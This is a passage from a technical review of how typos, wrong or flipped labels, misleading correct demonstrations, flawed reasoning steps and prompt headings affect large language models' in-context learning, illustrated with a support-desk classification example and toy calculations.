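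The effect of reasoning is equally unclear. Across the four benchmarks, keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. The older GPT-4o lost 8.0 points. In the pseudo-word experiment, reasoning made GPT-5.4 less sensitive, but the questions in that experiment were intact. When a question contains typos, a long chain of reasoning might build on a misread word. Problems with extracting the final answer could also explain the gap.

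Results for smaller models on MMLU conflict. Suresh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.7 points with typos in 5% of the words, but Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B lost only 0.6 points with typos in 10%. The models may differ that much, or the gap may come from differences in the two teams' typos and prompts. Telling which would require testing both models on the same misspelt questions under the same scoring rules.

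GPT-5.4, the newest closed model in these typo tests, performed worse with typos, which is evidence that they still affect newer models. However, the test was small, and its results conflict with those for GPT-5.2. The typo tests do not cover closed models released since GPT-5.4.

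## Whether the labels in demonstrations have to be correct

The support desk's prompt also contains a complaint mislabeled as "billing question", an error that a spellchecker can't catch. In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that models did almost as well with random labels in the demonstrations as with correct ones, which suggests that the mislabeled complaint is harmless. Later studies found that wrong labels could push accuracy far below chance. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies tested different kinds of wrong labels on different models.

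### Kinds of wrong label

The examples stored in a real system probably include a few wrong labels among many correct ones. Researchers more often test random labels or systematically flipped ones, where, for example, every positive film review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

As noted earlier, random labels are right half the time with two labels and a sixth of the time with six, so an 8-shot prompt contains 4 wrong labels on average in the first case and 6.7 in the second. This assumes that every label has the same chance of being drawn. More generally, with p(c) for the share of items whose true label is c, and q(c) for the probability of drawing c:

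share right by chance = Σ p(c) · q(c), over all labels c

Some researchers draw random labels in proportion to how common each label is. If 90% of messages have one label and 10% have the other, 82% of the random labels will be correct (0.9² + 0.1²), so the test is much milder.

Flipped labels contain as much information as correct ones about which inputs belong to which label, but in reverse, whereas random labels contain none. More than two labels can be flipped in several ways, and a common one is to replace each label with the next in a fixed order. At the support desk, every billing question would be labeled a billing dispute, every billing dispute a delivery problem, and so on.

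### The 2022 experiments

Min and colleagues tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest was the base version of GPT-3. One of the smallest, MetaICL, had received extra training in doing tasks from demonstrations. They used each model in two ways, which is why they count twelve models. The direct method is the rule given earlier, which picks the most probable label. The channel method picks the label after which the input is most probable:

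ŷ = arg max p(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

The 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, covered sentiment, paraphrases, natural language inference, hate speech, question answering and sentence completion. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data. The two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets to save money, so there is less evidence for them.

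Replacing all the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. MetaICL lost less than 1 point. The loss also stayed small when the number of demonstrations changed, and when templates written for each task replaced the bare ones.

A further test on nine of the datasets used only wrong labels. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple-choice tasks. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain in multiple-choice tasks, but its performance in classification fell by nearly 10%.

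Because correct labels contributed so little to the gain, the researchers tested what else in the demonstrations could explain it. They changed the other parts one at a time, using MetaICL and GPT-J with both methods.

| Change to the demonstrations | What it would look like at the support desk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated input text | Sentences from news articles, with random categories | 3 to 16 points below real inputs with random labels, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
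| Unrelated label set | Customer messages labelled "unanimity" or "wave" | 5 to 16 points below random labels from the right set with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| No pairs | Only the messages, or only the categories | Close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

Demonstrations in the right format helped even when their content was useless. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its gain from demonstrations in classification when the prompt paired random news sentences with random labels from the task's label set. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and the format for presenting the two together.

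The test with news sentences is also relevant to the out-of-distribution demonstrations discussed earlier. If the shop borrowed messages from a software company, the unfamiliar text might do more harm than a few wrong labels. But news sentences differ from customer complaints much more than another company's support messages do. The support desk's instruction also lists the six categories, so its demonstrations add less information about the label set than in most of these experiments.

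It takes separate evidence to show that random labels barely hurt performance, that models ignore the labels, and that a store full of labelling errors is harmless, because none of these claims establishes the next.

### Random labels sometimes do a lot of damage

The drops of 0 to 5 points are averages over many datasets. In the same experiments, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* repeated the test on 17 classification datasets with the direct method. It measured accuracy, whereas Min and colleagues had scored classification with macro-F1, which gives rare and common labels equal weight.

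The slope of accuracy against the percentage of correct labels ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with an average of 0.309. On the most sensitive dataset, which concerned hate speech, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Some of the datasets with slopes below 0.1 were uninformative, because the models did poorly even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

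However, the 80-point gap could arise even if GPT-J hadn't learned which messages were hateful. Suppose 90% of the messages are harmless, and the model just repeats the most common label in its prompt. It would always answer "harmless" when the labels are correct, for 90% accuracy, and always answer "hateful" when they are flipped, for 10%. Accuracy would fall by 80 points, but macro-F1 would fall by only about 38, from 47 to 9, so part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the choice of score.

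*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports that when the researchers balanced the demonstration labels for several datasets with uneven label frequencies, the average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and 0.308 for GPT-J. Label frequency therefore explains only part of the sensitivity.

The slope also depended on the setup. It was lower with the channel method, which half of the twelve models in the 2022 experiments used. It rose with more demonstrations and fell with a more detailed task description. Calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for certain labels, lowered the slope and usually improved accuracy. The first claim is therefore true of the averages in the 2022 experiments, but a developer cannot rely on it for a particular task.

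### Labels can matter even when the answer stays the same

The labels in demonstrations may change the probabilities a model gives to possible answers without changing the answer it picks. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the correct label. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fitted in the prompt. They drew the random labels from the training data, so common labels stayed common.

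When a model did better than guessing after seeing correctly labeled demonstrations, replacing those labels with random ones almost always lowered the log likelihood of the correct answer. For Llama 2 70B, the average log likelihood fell by 0.51 on film reviews, which means that the typical probability of the correct label shrank by 40% (1 − e^−0.51). On news topics it fell by 0.80, a 55% drop in probability. On one paraphrase task it fell by only 0.04. Accuracy often changed less than probability did, but for some Llama models it fell close to the level of guessing.

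Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the 2022 experiments found so little effect. Those experiments did not measure probabilities, and they mostly used 16 demonstrations, although random labels do more damage as the number of demonstrations grows. They included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, while larger models reacted more strongly. Some of the scores may also have been close to chance.

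In a separate test, the researchers asked models to identify who wrote private messages between two members of the research team. The messages had never been published, so the models could learn each writer's style only from the labelled demonstrations. All the models except the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B did better than guessing, which is hard to explain if models ignore the labels.

### When the labels are flipped

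Random labels contain no rule, so they can't show whether a model would follow a new one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels in six two-label tasks, using 16 demonstrations per label, and left the test labels unchanged. With every demonstration label flipped, a model that normally scored 90% would stay at 90% if it ignored the demonstrations and fall to 10% if it followed them perfectly.

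The small models' accuracy barely changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the labels were flipped, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model only fell to about 50%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override what a model learned in pre-training emerges as models get larger.

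That conclusion is partly circular, because the researchers count GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as a small model on the grounds that it behaves like one in this test. OpenAI had also not published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models provide cleaner evidence because they differed only in size. Among these, accuracy with flipped labels fell as low as 31%.

Instruction tuning made the PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. None of the tuned versions scored below random guessing, even with every label flipped. The same versions were better than their untuned counterparts at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", with the smallest gaining 9.6 points. Tuning seems to have strengthened the models' learning from examples, but strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of familiar labels more.

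Kossen and colleagues dispute both halves of the size-based explanation. The models they tested, some with only 7 billion parameters, learned flipped labels well enough to do better than guessing on many tasks, so smaller models did change their predictions. But even the large models remained less certain with flipped labels than with correct ones. This gap levelled off as the prompt filled with demonstrations, which suggests that adding more would not have closed it. Telling the models about the flipped labels helped when there were few demonstrations, but not when there were many.

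Part of this dispute is about what counts as overriding a prior, the answer a model tends to give before it sees any demonstrations. Wei and colleagues test whether the model gives the flipped answer more often than not, while Kossen and colleagues test whether it eventually follows a flipped rule as confidently as the usual one. Text-davinci-002 passes the first test but probably not the second, since it followed the correct labels 90.3% of the time and the flipped ones 77.5%. The first, weaker test is the relevant one for the support desk, because a model can send a complaint to the wrong team without completely abandoning its prior.

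### Eight newer models

Newer and smaller models can also follow flipped labels, according to the results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), although the paper concludes the opposite. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight classification tasks. The models saw up to eight demonstrations, with labels that were either all correct or all flipped. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones.

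The paper's main evidence against flipping is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. With y for the model's answer, y* for the true label and φ(y*) for the flipped one, it is:

override rate = P(y = y* and y = φ(y*))

A flipped label differs by definition from the true one, so no answer can match both. The rate of answers that match both would be zero whether a model followed every flipped label or ignored them all. It therefore provides no evidence about whether models can learn the flipped rule.

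The paper's other measure, the share of answers that match the flipped label, is informative. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct it was 52.6% on SST-2, a two-label dataset of film reviews. Accuracy on this dataset, in percent, shows how much the models differed:

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight correct | One flipped | Four flipped | Eight flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
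| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 63.8 | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.2 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The flipped columns give the total number of demonstrations, so in the "one flipped" column the model saw one wrong example and no correct ones. With eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time. On hate speech it did so even more often, with accuracy falling to 34.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 1B fell to about 36% on the same task. None of these models had learned the flipped rule well. But Wei and colleagues treated accuracy clearly below 50% on a two-label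 task as the sign of overriding, and here it appeared in much smaller models with a quarter of the demonstrations.

Size alone does not explain which models followed the flipped labels. Gemma 3 4B kept 81.6% accuracy on the film reviews, while the larger 12B version fell to 63.0%. Instruction tuning again seems to have made a difference. With eight flipped labels, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than the tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks.

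On QQP, one of the paraphrase tasks, demonstrations helped even when all their labels were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 78.4% with eight correctly labeled ones and 71.6% with eight whose labels were flipped. The flipped demonstrations gave most of the improvement that the correct ones did, much as in the 2022 experiments.

None of the tests in this section includes a model from 2026 or a reasoning model. Text-davinci-002 and PaLM are outdated, and the results for the eight open models are weak evidence of how a far larger model that can reason before it answers would behave. Such a model might recognize that a label contradicts the instruction and ignore it, or it might treat the label as the deployer's convention and follow it more faithfully than an older model would.

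### Recognising a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help a model in two ways, which Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate. In task recognition, the model works out from the inputs and the label set which task it faces, and then applies what it learned in pre-training. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and labels from the pairs themselves. If a model relied only on recognition, its answer would not depend on which label stood next to which input:

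p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model can identify the task from a prompt full of film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", even if the labels are wrong. But recognizing the task doesn't help it apply a support desk's own rule about which double charges count as disputes.

The researchers tested GPT-3, Llama and OPT models on 16 datasets. To measure recognition, they gave the demonstrations random labels, which broke the link between inputs and labels. To measure learning, they kept that link consistent but replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They also removed all task descriptions and reassigned the replacements for each test item, so that a model could not rely on a label's meaning.

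With random labels, accuracy hardly changed as the models or the number of demonstrations grew. Even with just eight demonstrations, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above chance. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily as they received more examples. Given 32 examples, the largest did much better with abstract labels assigned consistently than with familiar labels assigned at random. The improvement was slower on natural language inference than on sentiment, so learning a harder task this way seems to require more examples or a more capable model.

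These results explain why the earlier findings differ. Random labels mostly preserve a model's ability to recognize the task, but they remove what it could have learned from the pairs. The models in the 2022 experiments were mostly small and learned little from the pairs, so random labels reduced their accuracy only slightly. With flipped labels, the two abilities favor different answers, and accuracy depends on which ability is stronger.

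A toy calculation shows the difference. Take a task with two labels, and let r be the log-odds of the right answer once the model has recognised the task. Each correct demonstration adds a weight w, and each wrong one subtracts it:

log [P(right) / P(wrong)] = r + w · (correct labels − wrong labels)

With r = 2 and eight demonstrations, the probability of the right answer, in percent, is:

| Weight of a demonstration | All correct | One wrong | Four wrong | All flipped |
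|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 83.2 |
| 0.40 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 23.1 |

When half the labels are wrong, the accuracy of a model that learns little from labels drops by 3.6 points, which is within the range found in the 2022 experiments. A model that learns a lot from labels benefits more from correct ones, but its accuracy falls far below 50% when all of them are flipped. One wrong label out of eight lowers either model's accuracy by less than a point because the other seven outweigh it.

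The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one is less clear in real models. Pan and colleagues point out that a model could also match abstract labels to a concept from pre-training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. The two abilities may not be independent either. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured both during training and found that they competed. Models did worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

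### From random labels to a store with errors

The toy calculation suggests that a few wrong labels in a store do little harm, but it assumes that errors are unrelated and all demonstrations count equally. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that small transformers tolerated moderate random noise when inferring a linear function from input-output pairs. This supports the idea that unrelated errors can cancel out. However, the networks were trained only on numbers, so they had no prior about what a label such as "billing dispute" means.

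Employees often make related errors. If several of them confuse billing questions with billing disputes, the wrong labels are consistent, and for double charges the prompt begins to resemble one with flipped labels. The position of an error also matters. When Kossen and colleagues switched between correct and flipped labels partway through the prompt, the models favoured whichever kind came last, even after equal numbers of both. A misfiled complaint just before the new message could therefore do more harm than the same complaint at the start of the list.

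The 2022 experiments also drew their demonstrations at random, whereas the support desk retrieves the most similar messages. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) tested random labels on demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the new input, and performance dropped significantly on almost all the datasets. This fits the earlier point that the misfiled complaint is most likely to mislead the model on similar messages.

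## Flawed demonstrations in reasoning tasks, and correct ones that mislead

When a film review in the prompt has the wrong label, a model can fall back on what it learned about sentiment in training. If a rule exists only in the demonstrations, they are the model's only evidence for it, and one wrong demonstration corrupts part of that evidence.

In the earlier toy calculation, where each demonstration had a weight of 0.40, one wrong label among eight lowered the probability of the right answer by less than one percentage point. Without a prior (r = 0), the same wrong label lowers it from 96.1% to 91.7%, a drop more than six times as large.

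### One broken pair out of five

Suppose a prompt asks a model to work out which operation the question mark stands for, and gives five solved pairs:

> 5 ? 3 = 8
>
> 9 ? 2 = 11
>
> 4 ? 6 = 24
>
> 7 ? 1 = 8
>
> 6 ? 9 = 15

The model then has to solve 8 ? 2. Four pairs fit addition, which gives 10, and the third fits only multiplication, which gives 16. Let ε be the probability that a pair is wrong, and suppose that a wrong pair is equally likely to follow either of the two other operations (multiplication and subtraction). If all three operations were equally likely at the start, the odds of addition against multiplication are:

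P(+) / P(×) = [(1 − ε)⁴ · (ε/2)] / [(1 − ε) · (ε/2)⁴] = [2(1 − ε) / ε]³

With ε at 0.1, the odds are 5,832 to 1. Even if 40% of pairs were wrong, the odds would still be 27 to 1, so anyone who allows for mistakes should answer 10.

Someone who assumes that every pair is correct needs a more complicated rule. "Multiply if both numbers are even, otherwise add" fits all five pairs and gives 16, so the third pair could be an exception rather than a mistake.

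Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models puzzles of this kind with four, six or eight demonstrations. In a second task, the models had to learn invented words, such as "zandolex" for "purple", from translated phrases. The researchers tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without demonstrations, the models scored 32 to 42% on the arithmetic puzzles, where guessing the operation gives about 33%, and at most 8% on the invented words. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82 to 99%.

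Breaking a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy still fell substantially when the other seven demonstrations were correct. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it used the broken demonstration's operation 81% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B did so 71% of the time. Choosing randomly between the two wrong operations would give about 50%, so the models were following the broken demonstration. The Qwen models did this with their thinking mode on, so writing out intermediate steps did not prevent it.

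The size of the loss also depended on where the broken pair stood, although every position carried equal evidence.

### Two rules inside the model

To see how one pair could outweigh several others, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each rule in the models' activations. With one broken pair in the prompt, the classifiers detected both the right and the wrong rule from the early and middle layers onwards. The researchers also converted each layer's activations into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and found that the models settled on a rule only in the late layers. In one set of results, the broken pair lowered the final probability of the right rule from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from 0 to 0.22.

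The researchers then looked for attention heads that could be responsible at each stage. With A for a head's attention to a demonstration and o for the head's output, they scored the heads of the first stage by:

vulnerability = A · ‖o(broken) − o(clean)‖ / ‖o(clean)‖

A head scores high if it attends strongly to a position and its output changes a lot when the pair there is broken. Most high-scoring heads were in the early and middle layers. The late layers contained "susceptible" heads, whose support for the right rule over the wrong one fell most when a pair was broken.

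Their remedy is to switch off five to ten of these heads. The paper's figure of over 10% for the improvement is a relative gain and describes only the best results. The best setting improved accuracy with a broken pair by 11.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, 10.3% for Qwen3-0.6B, 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9% for Qwen3-4B. Switching off random heads lowered accuracy, which supports the claim that the selected heads contribute to the problem. Developers who use a model through an API cannot switch off heads. Those who run their own model would have to check that these heads are not needed for correct prompts, since the typo neurons described earlier also mattered for correctly spelt text.

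### Correct is not the same as useful

A correct demonstration can mislead a model. Suppose the shop's stored examples include this message, correctly filed under "delivery": "I was charged twice in May and you sorted it out. Please send my next parcel to my office." It shares several words with a new complaint about a double charge, but "delivery" is the wrong category for that complaint.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the two properties separately. A demonstration is correct if its label is the one that the task assigns to its input. Its usefulness depends on the rest of the prompt and on the requests the model will receive. With D for the set of demonstrations, D∖i for the same set without demonstration i, and R for the model's error rate:

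usefulness of i = R(D∖i) − R(D)

A negative value means that the model makes more errors with the demonstration than without it.

The experiments changed a share of the demonstrations at once and left the test items alone. For film reviews, the researchers reversed the sentiment of a sentence and updated its label, so that "I can say" became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". For logic puzzles, they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises, and for word problems they added irrelevant numbers. The answers to the puzzles and word problems stayed the same. Accuracy on the film reviews, in percent, with 32 demonstrations was:

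| Model | No demonstrations | None changed | Half changed | Three quarters changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
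| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

Five of these eight models did clearly worse with every demonstration changed than with no demonstrations, although every label was correct. The likely reason is that, for a model relying on single words, "wonderful" next to "negative" amounts to a flipped label. When the researchers replaced the inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", most models lost little or nothing, so the negated sentences did more than make the task harder to recognise.

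Most of the loss occurred when at least three quarters of the demonstrations had changed. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.3 points with half of them changed, far less than the average loss from one broken pair in the rule-inference tasks. On film reviews, a model's prior is usually right and can offset a lot of misleading evidence. Larger models generally lost less, and the largest recent ones lost very little, but Llama 2 13B kept 97.3% with every demonstration changed, well above the 70B version.

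The same demonstrations often became useful when the test sentences also contained negations. On those sentences, Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.1% without demonstrations, 37.3% with ordinary, correct ones and 99.2% with negated ones. Of the 15 models tested, 11 did better on negated sentences with negated demonstrations than with ordinary ones, but Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B did much worse. A developer therefore can't judge how useful a demonstration is without knowing which requests the system will receive and which model will answer them.

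Irrelevant facts in the logic puzzles did less harm. On the hardest puzzles, with all eight demonstrations changed, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5 14B from 74.5% to 67.6%, while Qwen3.5 27B went from 87.1% to 86.6%. The word-problem results are weak evidence about current models, because Qiu and colleagues used only the Llama 2 family from 2023. On the more complex problems, the 7B version dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, and the two larger versions did not drop.

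The effect of position also varied by model. When the changed film reviews were closest to the test sentence, Llama 2 7B did worse than with random placement, but Llama 3.1 8B usually did better. Llama 3.1 8B was most vulnerable to changes at the start of the list. Moving doubtful demonstrations away from the new message therefore does not reliably help.

### Wrong steps before a right answer

Demonstrations for reasoning tasks usually include the steps between question and answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. A demonstration can therefore have a right answer but wrong steps. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, built a dataset of 26,391 questions to test how such demonstrations affect GPT-3.5, now several generations old.

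One of their tasks is addition in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. Adding 86 and 57 starts with 6 + 7 = 13, which is one nine and four ones, so the last digit is 4 and 1 carries over. Then 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, which is one nine and five, so the answer is 154. The researchers inserted pointless steps such as "13 + 8 = 21" into worked examples like this one, but left the other steps and the final answer intact. In another condition, they inserted true but irrelevant facts, such as facts about the world's oceans.

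The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent with three demonstrations and the largest amount of added material. The largest amount in the two arithmetic tasks was six inserted steps out of 14.

| Task | Correct steps only | Irrelevant steps added | Wrong steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Turning commands into symbols, same length | 32.7 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
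| Turning commands into symbols, greater length | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Family relationships | 45.7 | 41.4 | 28.3 |

Two wrong steps out of ten halved accuracy on base-9 addition, to 23.2%. Base-9 addition may be an especially bad case because the model's prior is decimal arithmetic, and a stray decimal sum in the demonstration reinforces that prior when the other steps are supposed to override it.

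Sampling several solutions and taking a vote raised accuracy in base 9 from 46.4% to 61.5% with correct demonstrations, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% with the demonstrations that had the most wrong steps. Voting removes random errors, but these were systematic because every sample came from the same flawed prompt. Zhou and colleagues had more success giving the model one demonstration known to be correct. The model rewrote the doubtful demonstrations by comparing them with the correct one, then solved the question in several ways and took a vote. This improved accuracy by an average of 17.8%.

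*EffiReason-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark of efficient reasoning, includes demonstrations with deleted, reordered or repeated steps. No test of wrong steps seems to be available for the leading models of 2026, so the size of the losses in the table is known only for older models.

### Do reasoning models need worked solutions?

Reasoning models may do better without worked solutions, even correct ones. DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without demonstrations for this reason, and OpenAI advised developers not to use chain-of-thought prompts with its reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem was that the usual demonstrations, written for weaker models, were too crude. They used long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 itself instead, and for each test question retrieved the most similar problems from 114,000 solved examples.

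Accuracy still fell for all five Qwen3 and R1-distilled models on both benchmarks, and it fell further with more demonstrations. On AIME 2025, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, the drops were 1 to 5% with one demonstration and 4 to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its exact figures are unreliable, but accuracy dropped in every case.

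The researchers give two reasons. Models copy steps from a problem that only looks similar, and they fail to transfer the method that would have helped. In one example, the solved problem forbids two neighbouring items, while the new question, about a row of chairs, forbids three adjacent occupied chairs. The model applied the two-neighbour rule to the chairs. The researchers count this as a failure of transfer, though it could equally be copying.

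Their main example of copying is weaker. The question concerns eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This step is correct, although the researchers treat it as an error copied from the demonstration. The eight digits add up to 36, and such a number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums are equal. The model also needed to add the condition that the last digit is even.

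One partial fix is to let the model reason with the demonstrations in view and then remove them before it writes the answer. This did better than ordinary prompting with one demonstration but worse than prompting with none. In a longer procedure, the model compares the demonstration's problem with the new one, extracts a general lesson and solves the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48% on AIME 2025. With further rounds of self-correction, it raised the 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model from 50% to 60%. But a simple vote among 32 solutions written without demonstrations reached 62%, so much of the gain may come from the extra computation.

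Later evidence on whether demonstrations lower accuracy is mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of the real world, a 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without demonstrations and 88 to 98% with them. *TEMPER* (2026) reports the same pattern in ordinary instruction-tuned models, which averaged 80.9% on GSM8K without worked examples and 74.9% with eight, probably because simple examples restrict how the models reason. In *LogiNumSynth* (2025), going from two demonstrations to three raised the answer accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by only 0.35 points.

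Base models often need worked solutions more. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that longer solutions in the demonstrations generally improved base models' scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, although demonstrations could limit the length of the models' reasoning on harder problems.

The newest closed models do benefit from demonstrations when the prompt contains information they could not already have. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models track positions in a graph they could know only from the prompt. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus all improved with up to 32 demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80%. The test suppressed written reasoning, so it does not contradict the findings on AIME. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6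 and two open models reasoned before answering, and their predictions came close to those of a reference predictor. When the prompt specified what would be true if its task description was wrong, models with reasoning relied less on a description that the demonstrations contradicted.

None of these tests repeats the AIME experiment on a leading 2026 reasoning model, and no such test seems to be available. Together, the existing tests suggest that demonstrations help when they supply a rule the model lacks and can hurt when they only show a capable model how to reason. The support desk's past messages supply such a rule because they record how its employees file complaints, so the advice against worked solutions is a poor reason to remove the messages.

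### The heading above a wrong statement

Developers usually put a heading such as "Example" or "Reference" above the material they add to a prompt. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested whether the choice of heading matters. They placed a false statement before each of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, in the form "The answer is (B)" followed by the text of that option, and varied only the heading. The adoption rate is the share of questions for which the model gave the planted wrong answer.

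The last column estimates how often a model would choose that option without any prompting, assuming ordinary errors spread evenly over nine wrong options. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Adoption, no heading | Adoption, "Instruction" | Adoption, "Example" | Expected from ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 72.4 | 95.6 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
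| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4 | 44.6 | 74.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 32.0 | 7.8 |

GPT-5.5 adopted the false statement in 80.2% of cases under the heading "Reference" and 71.6% under "Evidence", both close to its rate with no heading. "Example" produced the lowest rate in all four models, but the other headings ranked in no consistent order across the models. Llama 3 8B's highest rate, 88.4%, came under the made-up word "Zorple", so its high rates do not depend on a heading that sounds authoritative.

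The low rates under "Example" do not mean that wrong demonstrations are harmless. A real demonstration has its own question and answer, but this statement answered the current question. A model could reasonably take "Example: The answer is (B)" as an illustration of the reply format. In the arithmetic puzzles, where the broken pair was a real demonstration, models often followed it.

The effect also depended on the task. GPT-5.5 never adopted the result of a misleading earlier solution on GSM8K, where it had to calculate the answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the false statement into a short background passage for the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5 adopted it in 39.4% of cases under "Reference" and 23.2% under "Example".

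## Retrieving labelled examples from a pool that contains errors

Suppose 10% of the past messages in the support desk's store (researchers often say "pool") have the wrong category. With ε for the error rate and k for the number of retrieved messages, and assuming that errors are independent, the chance that a prompt contains at least one wrong label is:

P(at least one wrong) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ = 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

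More than half of the prompts contain at least one wrong label, although the average is only 0.8 per prompt. If 30% of the messages similar to the new one are mislabelled, 94% of prompts contain at least one wrong label and the average rises to 2.4.

On familiar tasks, one wrong label in eight often does little harm. The chance of several wrong labels grows much faster with the error rate:

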